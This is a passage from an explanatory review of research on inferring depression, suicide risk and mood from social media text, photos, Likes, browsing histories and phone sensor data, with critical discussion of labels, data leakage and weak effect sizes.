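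Human annotators would probably not be fooled by Omar's charity message, but like the model, they see only the text, so a high score shows that the model reproduces a reader's impression of the writer. Li and colleagues found that readers and writers often disagree even about the emotion in a post. Annotators also tend to notice explicit statements. In the DepTweet dataset, 73% of the tweets labelled depressed contained a word such as "depressed" or "depression", according to figures in *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025).

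In *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022) tested how the choice of labels affects a model's measured accuracy. They collected a year of Twitter data from 1,006 people who had filled in questionnaires on depression and eight other aspects of mental health. When they labelled users by whether their tweets contained depression-related keywords, their model reached an AUC of 0.83. When they labelled users by the depression questionnaire, the AUC was about 0.57, barely better than guessing. People who used the keywords did have somewhat higher depression scores, but the keyword labels greatly overstated how well the model could detect depression.

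A model that predicted the severity of depression in the same data reached a correlation of 0.16. It predicted generalised anxiety slightly better, at 0.21, and did about equally well for social anxiety. The model had picked up signs of general mental distress in people's language, rather than depression specifically. This is unsurprising because mental disorders often occur together, but an app using such a model could not tell users which condition to see a doctor about.

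In the review by Phiri and colleagues, the 16 studies that used a questionnaire or diagnostic criteria had a pooled correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.72 for the 20 that relied on users' own statements or didn't explain their labels. Tang and colleagues also found lower scores for models trained on questionnaires or clinical labels than for those trained on crowd-supplied tags. *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) describes models built on three common substitutes for a diagnosis, which did well on data labelled in the same way but poorly on psychiatric patients. Fisher and colleagues excluded studies based only on social media from their review, partly because many of them use the same text to define depression and to predict it.

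Announced diagnoses avoid some of this, since the user at least claims to have the condition. But Kelley and colleagues point out that someone who announces a diagnosis is not hiding it and probably isn't one of the undiagnosed people that screening is meant to find.

### Clinicians' labels and questionnaires

Zhang and colleagues found that models with clinician labels averaged a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for models with PHQ-9 labels. If better labels lowered the scores, clinicians' diagnoses should have produced the lowest. The researchers suggest that questionnaires are a less reliable standard, which is plausible because random errors in the labels limit any model's score.

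Their list of studies suggests another explanation. Seven of the eight models with clinician labels used transcribed speech, mostly from interviews and similar conversations, while all seven with questionnaire labels used written text such as messages, diaries and social media posts. People in clinical interviews answer questions about sleep, mood and daily life, so the transcripts contain far more relevant material than a set of posts. At least four of the eight models also compared patients with healthy volunteers, which leaves out the many people in between. The review can't separate the effect of the label from the effects of the text and the choice of participants, so it isn't good evidence that a model would reach 0.69 on social media posts.

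A model trained on interviews can also learn from the interviewer's questions instead of the participant's answers. More than half of the studies that Fisher and colleagues reviewed used the same collection of interviews between a virtual agent and participants, or an extended version of it. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites research showing that many models trained on this collection got their accuracy from the interviewer's scripted prompts. Follow-up questions about a diagnosis, for example, effectively reveal that the participant has one.

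### Changing the platform or the occasion

Models that have learned the habits of one group of users usually do worse on another. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) reports tests of three language classifiers trained on a public collection of posts with four mental health labels. Their AUC was about 0.98 on new posts from the same collection, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and to about 0.60 on Twitter. Tang and colleagues found only five studies that had tried such a test, with an average drop of 42.5 percentage points in correlation. That average may be unreliable, because one of the three papers they cite for it is, according to their reference list, about classifying biological cells.

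*A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* (O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of writing by the same people. Over nine weeks, 218 Australian adults supplied text messages and wrote diaries, essays, a holiday letter and imagined social media posts, in different orders. The researchers compared 113 language features with PHQ-9 scores. No feature was consistently related to depression across the tasks, and "I" words, the marker in the Facebook study, were not among the significant features. The markers also varied within a single task. The correlation between sadness words and depression was 0.18 in the first imagined post, then 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05 in the next three.

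The best model's predictions correlated with depression scores at 0.28. All the participants had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety when they joined, and correlations tend to be weaker among similar people. The model might do better in a more varied group, but the markers would still be unstable.

| Evidence on whole people | Source of the label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues, 1,006 Twitter users | Questionnaire | 0.16 |
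| O'Dea and colleagues, 218 adults, several kinds of writing | PHQ-9 | 0.28 |
| Eichstaedt and colleagues, 683 Facebook users | Medical records | About 0.33 (converted from AUC) |
| Phiri and colleagues, 16 pooled studies | Questionnaires or diagnostic criteria | 0.47 |

All four figures are well below the headline results. The pooled 0.47 is the highest, but it includes only the best model from each study and relies on the same kind of conversion. The evidence suggests that estimates of depression from a user's posts have a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.5 with an independent measure.

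Most of these studies used older methods, and larger language models could improve on them. So far, researchers have mostly tested such models on annotated posts. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that scored 0.75 (out of 1) at identifying depression-related emotions in posts without task-specific training, compared with 0.80 for a model trained for the task. Grading severity is harder. In *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025), a language model not trained for the task often failed to order posts from minimal to severe, while classifiers trained on the same labels did so consistently. Both studies measured agreement with the labels on the posts, so they provide only weak evidence about detecting depression in people. Testing a current model on Kelley and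 colleagues' data, with questionnaire scores as labels, would be more informative.

### Suicide risk

Labels are an even bigger problem for suicide. Attempts are rare, and researchers who collect anonymous posts can't find out what happened to the writers. Most researchers therefore have annotators judge the risk expressed in a post. Shared tasks, competitions in which every team receives the same data, have set the standard. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026) cites the 2024 CLPsych shared task, in which teams used large language models to find the passages in online posts that were evidence of suicide risk.

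A 2026 competition, the IEEE BigData Cup, combined several such tasks. Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, describe the data and one team's entry. The labelled posts came from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people who are thinking about suicide or worried about someone else. There were 1,635 of them, by 153 users. Trained annotators gave each post one of four levels, with definitions based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that clinicians use to assess risk:

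| Level | Meaning | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | No explicit mention of suicide | 37% |
| Ideation | Explicit suicidal thoughts without a plan | 32% |
| Behavior | Suicidal thoughts with self-harm or a plan | 24% |
| Attempt | A recent or past suicide attempt | 7% |

Teams had to predict the risk level, copy out the phrases that justified it, and mark which of 24 factors the post mentioned. The factors included risks such as hopelessness, which annotators found in 46% of posts, and protections such as a sense of responsibility. Feng and colleagues trained two sizes of an open language model, Qwen2.5, and averaged their predictions. In cross-validation they scored 0.84 for risk level, compared with 0.76 for an older and much smaller model trained on mental health text. They kept all of a user's posts in the same fold, so the models couldn't score higher by recognising a writer's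 style or circumstances. In the official test, on 378 posts by 36 other users, the team scored 0.81 for risk level and supporting phrases combined, and 0.69 for the factors.

The score of 0.84 is a weighted F1, which averages the scores for the four levels and gives common levels more weight. Attempts are only 7% of posts, so they have little influence on the average, even though a missed attempt is the most serious error for anyone hoping to prevent suicides. A model with an F1 of 0.88 on the other three levels and 0.30 on attempts would also score 0.84. Feng and colleagues' model may not be that unbalanced, but the overall score isn't enough to rule that out.

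A clinician using the Columbia scale can ask whether the patient has a plan, but annotators had only the post. A writer who described suicidal thoughts but left out an existing plan would therefore be labelled Ideation instead of Behavior. Someone who described surviving an attempt ten years ago would be labelled Attempt, the highest level, even if the post was meant to encourage others. The labels are a reasonable record of what people disclosed, and a model that reproduces them could help moderators of a busy forum decide which posts to read first.

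Finding people at risk among the general public is a different task, which companies such as Facebook have attempted with automated alerts. Posts on r/SuicideWatch come from people who chose to write in a forum about suicide, so a model trained only on them has few examples of ordinary jokes, song lyrics or news stories that mention death. The score of 0.84 measures agreement with annotators. No one followed the 153 users to see who later attempted suicide, so how well the model predicts attempts is unknown.

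## Photos, likes and viewing habits

Unlike most posts, a photo of a beach, a Like for a band or an evening of videos may contain no words about the person's life. Many people who never post still leave such traces, and researchers have searched them for signs of the same moods and disorders.

### Colours and faces on Instagram

One of the first studies of photos was *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (2017), by Reece and Danforth, two of the researchers who had compared depressed and healthy Twitter users. They recruited 166 Instagram users on Mechanical Turk, 71 of whom had a history of depression, and downloaded all 43,950 photos those users had posted. The depressed group also had to score at least 22 on the CES-D. The original article mistakenly said that people who scored 22 or more were excluded, and an erratum corrected this later in 2017. Of the 509 people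 who began the survey, 43% refused to share their Instagram data.

Software averaged the hue (from red to blue), saturation (vividness) and brightness of each photo's pixels and counted the faces. It also recorded likes, comments, posts per day and whether the user had applied a filter. Apart from the face count, none of these features describes what a photo shows.

Photos from the depressed group were bluer, greyer and darker on average, and received more comments but fewer likes. Depressed users posted more photos with faces, but with fewer faces per photo, which might mean smaller social circles or more selfies. They used filters less often, and when they did, they favoured one that turns photos black and white.

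The colour differences were too small to see by comparing two people's photos. On a scale from 0 to 1, brightness averaged 0.535 in the depressed group and 0.547 in the healthy group, while the typical spread within each group was about 0.14. The gaps in hue and saturation were even smaller relative to their spread.

The researchers then trained a classifier on "user-days", meaning all the photos one person posted on one day. It correctly identified 70% of the depressed group's user-days and 48% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 60%, compared with 54% for labeling every user-day as depressed. Using the same conversion as in the previous section, this is a correlation of about 0.2. A separate model, which used only photos from before the first diagnosis, correctly identified 32% of the depressed group's user-days and 83% of the others, for about the same correlation.

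Reece and Danforth concluded that their model improved considerably on general practitioners working without questionnaires. They took the doctors' accuracy from a review of 118 studies. More than half of the doctors' depression diagnoses were wrong, whereas most of the model's flags were right. But only 22% of the patients in the review were depressed, compared with 54% of the user-days in the Instagram data, and a test's flags are more often wrong when fewer people have the condition. Among 1,000 patients like those in the review, the Instagram model would flag 153 of the 219 depressed people and 408 of the 781 others. Only 27% of its flags would be right, or 35% for the pre-diagnosis model, compared with 42% of the doctors' diagnoses.

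Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers trained it on a random 70% of the user-days and tested it on the rest, so most people's photos probably appeared in both sets. The model could therefore have recognised individual users, a problem Feng and colleagues prevented by keeping each user's posts in the same set. The 24,713 user-days also came from only 166 people, which makes it hard to separate the effects of depression from the habits of a few frequent posters.

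Other Mechanical Turk workers rated 13,184 of the photos, without knowing who had posted them. They found the depressed users' photos slightly sadder and less happy. But their ratings were almost unrelated to the colour features, so photos that looked sad to people were not noticeably bluer or darker. Colour and sadness may be separate signals, or the colour differences may be due to chance in a small sample.

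Nobody appears to have repeated the study directly. The nearest follow-up, *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety* (Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2019), trained a model on 28,749 Facebook users to estimate depression and anxiety from language, checked it on 887 Twitter users who had filled in questionnaires, and applied it to 4,132 others. Users with higher estimated depression showed less positive emotion in their profile pictures and more often appeared alone instead of with friends. The second finding fits the lower face counts on Instagram. But the labels were predicted from language, so any picture feature that goes with a certain way of writing would show up, whether or not it was related to depression.

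The evidence on colour is also limited. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* compared 34 patients with 34 healthy volunteers. The patients' photos were less vivid than the volunteers', as in the depression study, but no bluer. Muted colours might go with mental illness in general, but a difference this modest between two groups of 34 could also be due to chance.

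### Why a face is weak evidence

Many of these photos show the user's own face. In *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) examined the common belief that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have a distinctive facial expression. According to the Association for Psychological Science, which published the review, they reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that typical study designs miss how much people vary in showing and interpreting emotion.

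People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. Barrett told *The Times* in 2019 that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and an essay on Pocket puts the figure at about 35% for people in urban cultures. People also scowl when they aren't angry, for instance when they concentrate or squint into the sun. Suppose Paul is angry in 10 of 100 photos and scowls in 3 of those, and he scowls in 9 of the other 90 for unrelated reasons. Software that labels every scowl as anger would be right 3 times out of 12 and would miss 7 of the 10 photos where he was angry.

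Context can reverse the meaning of a facial expression. Barrett's *Context Reconsidered* shows a close-up of a woman whose expression is easy to misread. The full photo shows that she is Serena Williams, triumphant just after beating her sister at the 2008 US Open.

Research on faces has often avoided this difficulty by using posed expressions. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that psychologists have confused three questions: what people's faces do when they feel something, how well observers can tell what they feel, and how observers respond to a face regardless of what the person feels. Posed faces can be used to study only the last of these. Software trained on posed faces has the same limitation, because its labels record the emotion someone meant to portray. These portrayals also vary. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors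 demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, found that actors did not stick to the standard face for each emotion.

Self-presentation affects pictures as well as posts. Guntuku and colleagues suggest it explains why the profile pictures of users with higher estimated depression showed less happiness but not more sadness.

Facial expressions carry some information about feelings. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 emotional videos. The average facial reaction to a video very accurately predicted the average feeling viewers reported. Individual reactions varied widely, so, as with national mood, software could estimate the average feeling much more accurately than an individual viewer's.

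Vision-language models, AI systems that process images as well as text, can analyse a whole scene and might recognise a tennis final where older software would detect only a face. They can also compare many photos, including a user's entire library. But there seems to be no published test of how well they identify what the person in a photo felt, as opposed to what viewers think that person felt.

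### From Likes to traits

The Facebook study by Kosinski and colleagues shows that a simple trace can reveal much more about some attributes than about others. Their data formed a table with a row for each of 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the user had liked that item and 0 otherwise, and only about 10 million cells, or 0.3%, held a 1. A model with a separate weight for every column would have almost as many weights as users to learn from, so it would mostly learn chance patterns.

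The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a method that finds Likes which tend to occur together and combines them into a small number of new columns, called components. This invented table has five users and four Likes:

| User | Hiking | Camping | Chess | Sudoku | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Lena | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 |
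| Ines | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Paul | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Component 1 gives hiking a weight of 0.79 and camping 0.62, and component 2 gives chess and sudoku 0.71 each. A user's score on a component is the sum of the weights of the things they liked. These two scores per person hold nearly all the information in the original four columns. Ines has never liked camping, but her score on component 1 is near Omar's and Lena's, so what a model learns about them will partly apply to her.

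Kosinski and colleagues kept 100 components for most attributes and fitted a weighted sum. For age, the formula was

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where each C is a user's score on one component, and the model learns α and the β weights from users whose age it knows. For yes-or-no attributes, logistic regression turned a similar sum into a probability.

| Attribute | Accuracy on new users |
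|---|---|
| African American or white | AUC 0.95 |
| Male or female | AUC 0.93 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC 0.85 |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | AUC 0.60 |
| Age | r = 0.75 |
| Openness to experience (a personality trait) | r = 0.43 |
| Intelligence test score | r = 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | r = 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.17 means that likes explain about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction, and it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. Likes therefore predict life satisfaction poorly, although they predict ethnicity and gender very well.

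The life satisfaction model learned from 2,340 users, far fewer than the 57,505 for gender, but a shortage of data does not explain its weaker performance, because the intelligence model had only 1,350 users and did much better. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that answers about life satisfaction partly reflect the mood of the day, whereas Likes build up over a long period. Another likely reason is that tastes differ a lot between age groups, sexes and cultures, but satisfied and dissatisfied people of the same background enjoy much the same bands and television shows.

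Users can't easily tell which Likes are revealing. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears". Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no obvious connection.

The personality results were between the two extremes. Kosinski and colleagues compared the 0.43 correlation for openness with the 0.50 correlation between two tests taken by the same person, and concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as a test score. This was too generous, because if two imperfect tests correlate at 0.50, a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with either of them at about √0.50, or 0.71, so predictions could still improve a lot. Later meta-analyses cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* found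 an average correlation of around 0.3 to 0.4 between digital traces and personality traits.

### The tone of web pages

Unlike Likes, which are public, browsing histories show what people read when they aren't addressing anyone. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, collected the histories of 287 people who browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days, and of another 447 who browsed once for 30 minutes. They scored the text of each page with a list of positive and negative words, which matched human ratings of pages slightly better than a language model did. Word lists did poorly at detecting writers' feelings, but this study used them only to measure the tone of a page.

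People who read more negative pages reported more psychological symptoms, with correlations of 0.13 in the first group and 0.14 in the second. Negative browsing accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms. The link was about equally strong for anxiety and depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts, so it is little help in identifying which problem a person has. Positive pages showed no consistent relationship with symptoms. Participants knew they would be sharing their browsing histories, and the method missed images, videos and most password-protected sites.

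Participants who were in a worse mood before browsing chose more negative pages, and those who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards, even allowing for their earlier mood. To test cause and effect, Kelly and Sharot assigned 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The group that read negative pages reported a clearly worse mood, and the type of page accounted for about 15% of the remaining variation in mood. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and the negative group chose more negative pages than the neutral group, a difference of slightly less than half a standard deviation.

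The first half of this experiment is convincing because the researchers chose the pages, which were meant to differ only in tone. The second half is less clear, since someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity, without being in a worse mood. Kelly and Sharot describe a loop in which low mood and negative reading reinforce each other and may perpetuate mental health problems, but they measured mood over minutes and did not follow anyone's symptoms over time.

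They also tested labels on search results showing whether each page tended to make readers "feel better" or "feel worse". Of 109 people, the roughly half who saw the labels picked fewer negative pages than the rest. In a follow-up with 200 people, mood was better after the more positive pages. But everyone saw the labels and chose their own pages, so the follow-up doesn't show that labels improve mood.

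### A year of screenshots

Browsing histories leave out apps, private messages and most of what people watch. Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, tried to capture all of it. Software on the phones of 145 adults recruited in the United States took a screenshot every five seconds during use for up to a year, producing 111 million images. Participants also filled in questionnaires on depression and anxiety every two weeks, 24 times on average.

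A neural network rated each screenshot for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 9, using the faces, scenes and objects in the image. The researchers averaged the ratings for each day. Agreement with human raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for arousal but only 0.40 for valence. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the network may miss the meaning of text. If Ines reads a message that her friend is seriously ill, the network may well rate the screenshot neutral because it shows only a few lines of text on a plain background.

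Participants scored higher on depression when their screen content had been more negative than was usual for them. The effect was 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 60 for each standard deviation of valence, and it was strongest on days when the content was also calm rather than exciting. Negative content alone made no difference to anxiety scores, but content that was both negative and calm again went with higher scores.

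An effect of 0.36 points is very small when a participant's scores typically moved up and down by almost 6 points for reasons the model didn't capture. The effect also varied greatly between people. If individual effects follow the bell curve that the model assumes, about 42% of participants had lower depression scores when their content was more negative. For example, a fan of crime dramas may watch most of them when life is going well. Negative content would then be a misleading warning sign for these participants.

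The result is also less certain than it looks. The analysis matched each day's content to the next questionnaire, so about 15 days of content shared each depression score, but the published model appears to treat those days as separate observations. That would overstate the evidence for an effect, and the main effect only just reached statistical significance.

People whose content was generally more negative than others' were no more depressed. This may not contradict the browsing study, because a sample of 145 would detect a correlation of 0.13 only about a third of the time. Either way, this kind of measure is of little use for identifying which users are depressed.

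### Phones and computers

What people do on a device may matter as much as the tone of the content. For *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) recorded the apps and websites that 1,146 German adults used over six months and gave them the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every month. They analysed phones and computers separately and sorted activity into eight categories, such as news, shopping and social media, instead of adding everything up as screen time.

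On phones, they compared the 177 people whose PHQ-9 scores averaged 10 or more with the 392 who averaged 5 or less:

| Phone use | Average score 10 or more | Average score 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | 55 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Share of activity between midnight and 6 a.m. | 15% | 11% |
| Social media per day | 34 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Messaging per day | 22 minutes | 16 minutes |
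| Entertainment per day | 22 minutes | 13 minutes |

Session length differed most between the groups, relative to the spread within them. Even so, a random person from the high-scoring group would have longer sessions than a random person from the low-scoring group only about 60% of the time. The comparison also left out everyone with scores in between, which makes the groups easier to tell apart. It didn't adjust for age either, and younger people may both feel worse and use their phones more at night.

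On computers, the only clear difference between the groups was in adult content, which the high-scoring group viewed for under a minute a day and the low-scoring group for about five minutes. In models that did adjust for age, gender, income and whether someone was a morning or evening person, people with more physical symptoms, such as fatigue and poor sleep, spent less time on news and shopping on their computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tired person can use a phone lying down but has to sit up at a desk to use a computer. This is plausible, although their data didn't record posture.

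These models covered 78 combinations of 13 features, three kinds of symptoms and two devices. Seven of the associations were significant at the usual 5% level, when about four would be expected by chance. The most reliable are probably those with more night-time activity on phones and less adult content on computers. Together, the features and personal characteristics explained 3% to 10% of the variation in symptoms.

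Wang and colleagues argue that the opposite patterns on phones and computers may explain why earlier studies of screen time reached conflicting results. Adding the two kinds of use together could hide both patterns, because more phone use would offset less computer use. However, only 272 participants supplied data from both devices, so the contrast is mostly between different people. Comparing phone use with computer use within each of those participants would be a better test.

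The study also had little chance of detecting changes within a person, because about 79% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores came from lasting differences between participants. The share was similar in the screenshot study. To test whether viewing habits can reveal that someone's depression is getting worse, researchers would need participants whose depression changes considerably during the study, such as patients starting or stopping treatment.

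## Phone sensors and usage logs

The German study of phones and computers recorded which apps people opened, but not whether they were lying in bed or sitting on a train. A phone's sensors can provide some of that information, and they keep recording while the phone is in a pocket.

### From readings to features

Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026), in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults*, used the research app Beiwe to record a phone's position every second and its acceleration ten times a second, for one minute in every eleven. This gives almost 8,000 positions a day, which software reduces to a few daily numbers. The app also logged when the screen locked and unlocked.

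Software has to identify a person's home before it can calculate how much time they spend there. *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* (Müller, Chen and colleagues, 2021) grouped nearby positions into places and treated the place where the phone was most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as home. This rule would mistake the hospital for the home of a nurse who always works nights.

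Entropy describes how evenly someone divides their time between places. The formula is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of time spent at each place. Suppose Omar spends 12 hours of the day at home, 6 on campus and 6 at a friend's flat, while Ruth spends 22 hours at home, 1 on campus and 1 in a shop. Omar's entropy is 1.04 and Ruth's is 0.34, because she is nearly always at home.

Measures of routine compare where a person is at the same hour on different days. Phanord and colleagues found that the students with regular routines were also the ones who stayed at home a lot, so they merged the two measures into one. But depression might be expected both to keep people at home and to disrupt their routine, and the merged measure can't show both.

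No phone sensor detects sleep directly. Phanord and colleagues estimated it from the time when gaps between screen unlocks overlapped with periods when the phone was still. If Ines locks her phone at 11.30 p.m. and unlocks it at 7.30 a.m., but it lies still only from 12.10 to 7 a.m., her estimated sleep is 6 hours 50 minutes. The estimate would be the same if she lay awake for two of those hours without touching her phone.

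Measuring typing rhythm requires a special keyboard app that times keystrokes and counts uses of the backspace key. *Keying Into Cognition* (2026) describes a way to get information about sleep and daily rhythm from typing alone.

### Why depression might change these numbers

Phone data may reflect the symptoms of depression. People who lose interest in things and feel tired tend to go out less, which should reduce the distance they travel and the number of places they visit. Disturbed sleep should shorten the period at night when the phone is unused and increase the number of unlocks. Slower thinking and movement might slow down typing. Reduced mobility can also worsen depression. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility* cites surveys in which reduced mobility came before worse depression, as well as the reverse.

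The links are real but weak. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 19 studies with 2,930 participants and estimated the correlation between each location feature and people's depression scores:

| Feature | Meaning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Total distance travelled | −0.25 |
| Location variance | Spread of the recorded positions | −0.17 |
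| Entropy | How evenly time is divided between places | −0.13 |
| Number of places | Distinct places visited | −0.11 |
| Time at home | Share of time spent at home | 0.10 |

Distance travelled, the strongest measure, accounts for about 6% of the variation in depression scores, and time at home for about 1%. These figures may be too high, because 79% of the studies were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably, and Terhorst and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. All the figures come from comparing different people. Only three studies examined whether the same person's depression rose when they moved less, and their methods differed too much to combine their results.

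Evidence on typing is less consistent. According to *Tapping into truth* (2025), one study linked depression to slower typing, while another found this link only when it followed the same people over time. A study of adolescents found that those with more symptoms typed faster, but the link was weak and disappeared after correction for the number of tests.

Location features also lack context. As Müller and colleagues point out, someone may spend long hours at home because of childcare, remote work, flu or severe depression, and the GPS data for all four can look much the same.

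### Twenty-four students for a year

Phanord and colleagues tried to predict mood from such features. They followed 24 undergraduates at the University of Colorado Boulder, aged 18 to 21, for up to a year. Every afternoon, the researchers used Beiwe to ask the students to rate their sadness, happiness, interest and pleasure, irritability, and stress from 0 to 100. They had not recruited students for depression, and the average sadness rating was only 16.

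Missing data were a problem from the start. The researchers removed days with long gaps in the sensor record and almost five months affected by a server fault, leaving 2,786 of 8,218 data points, or about 116 per student.

Researchers trained a model made of many small decision trees on 21 features. In the standard test, which split the days at random, its predictions correlated with the students' ratings at 0.38 for sadness and up to 0.63 for happiness. These correlations are high for this field, but most students had days in both the training and test data. When the researchers tested the model on students left out of the training data, it did no better than guessing the average.

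| Information given to the model | Tested on | R-squared, across the five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor features | Other days from the same students | 0.14 to 0.38 |
| Sensor features | Students not in the training data | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| The student's identity only | Other days from the same students | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| Identity and sensor features | Other days from the same students | 0.18 to 0.49 |

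The model in the third row uses only a student's identity, so it can only predict that student's usual self-rating. It still beat the sensor model and matched the model that used both identity and sensor data. Students differed a lot in their usual self-ratings, and a year of sensor data added almost nothing to what identity alone could predict.

Phanord and colleagues also trained a separate model for each student. These personalised models had the highest R-squared values, 0.22 to 0.54, when the researchers pooled all the predictions. But a model can raise its pooled score by separating generally cheerful students from gloomier ones, and guessing each student's average scored 0.16 to 0.50. When the researchers evaluated each test portion separately, the personalised models scored between −0.16 and −0.06, worse than guessing the average.

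These results don't rule out that phone data contains information about mood. With 24 students, a model would struggle to learn a general rule even if one existed, and 116 days may be too few to learn a personal rule. However, the details don't suggest that the models missed a rule. Phone unlocks, the feature that most often mattered for predicting happiness, ranked among the four most important features for only half of the students.

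### Recognising the person

A simple example in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* shows how this happens. Researchers want to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed. They have ten recordings each from two healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2.

If the researchers split the recordings at random, every person appears in both the training and the test data. The model can learn that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means Parkinson's, and it scores 100%. If they instead test on one person at a time and train on the others, the slow healthy walker looks like a patient and the fast patient looks healthy, so accuracy falls to about 50%. In the first test, the model had learned to recognize four people whose diagnoses were in the training data. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test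 answers gets into the training data. The Instagram study's random split of user-days allowed the same leakage.

Real sensor data make people easy to recognise because home, commute and bedtime form a distinctive pattern. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *GLOBEM Dataset*, tested this on phone and fitness-tracker data from 497 students, some of whom took part in several years, for a total of 705 person-years. They gave a small model 50 days of data from each person-year, then had it identify which person-year a new day came from. It was right 46% of the time, compared with about once in 700 attempts for guessing. With only one day of data per person-year, it was right 8% of the time.

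According to Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, researchers commonly put the same person's measurements in both sets. How to avoid the problem depends on what the model is for:

- If an app will assess new users, the test should use only people who were not in the training data.
- If it will follow one person, the model should train on earlier days and predict later ones. It should also have to beat a simple guess, such as the person's average or most recent rating.
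- For a diagnosis, researchers can shuffle the labels between people and train the model again. Any link between behaviour and illness is then gone, so a model that still scores well on randomly split data must be recognising people.

*Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* (2026) used phone and wearable data to track the severity of individual participants' depressive symptoms over a year. The data improved on a simple personal baseline for some participants but not others, and the paper concludes that the gains don't justify immediate clinical use.

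Testing a model only on people left out of its training data is not a complete safeguard, as M. A. Little argues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. A model can also learn to tell groups apart. *Using wearable data to detect depression severity across clinical and non-clinical samples* (2026) combined psychiatric outpatients with students, and its models relied heavily on differences between the two samples. Patients are usually more depressed than students, so anything that separates the groups, such as age or daily timetable, will seem to predict depression.

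### Larger samples

Müller and colleagues used the same procedure to detect depression in two groups, both of which answered questions about depressive symptoms for two weeks in an app called MindDoc. Among 57 students at one American university, location data separated those with at least mild depression from the others with an AUC of 0.82. Among 5,262 app users from across the United States, the AUC was 0.57. In the larger group, age, gender and other demographic data alone gave an AUC of 0.59, and adding location and step counts raised this only to 0.60.

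One explanation is that students share a timetable, so a student who stays home stands out, whereas adults in general stay home for many reasons. Müller and colleagues tested part of this idea by training separate models for narrower groups, such as users of a similar age or with similar movement patterns, but this didn't help. The demographic models had an average AUC of 0.52, and the best reached 0.65. The researchers suggest that students at one university share other things besides demographics, such as the university's rules and routines.

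The 0.82 may also be partly luck. The model had 170 location features but only 57 students, and each test used about 11 of those students. The researchers repeated the split 100 times, which made the average steadier but added no new students. The larger study, with 5,262 people, is a far more reliable test, though people who download a mood-tracking app may not resemble the general public.

The GLOBEM benchmark tested whether better algorithms would solve the problem. Xu and colleagues collected data at the University of Washington for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. They compared 18 algorithms, nine from earlier depression studies and nine designed to cope with changing conditions. Each algorithm used four weeks of a student's data to predict whether the student would score above a low cut-off on a questionnaire. One of the two questionnaires also covered anxiety, so "depression"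 is a loose label. The study measured the algorithms' performance by balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.50.

| Test | Algorithm that did best on the same students' later weeks | Best result of any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Same students, later weeks of the same spring | 0.69 | 0.69 |
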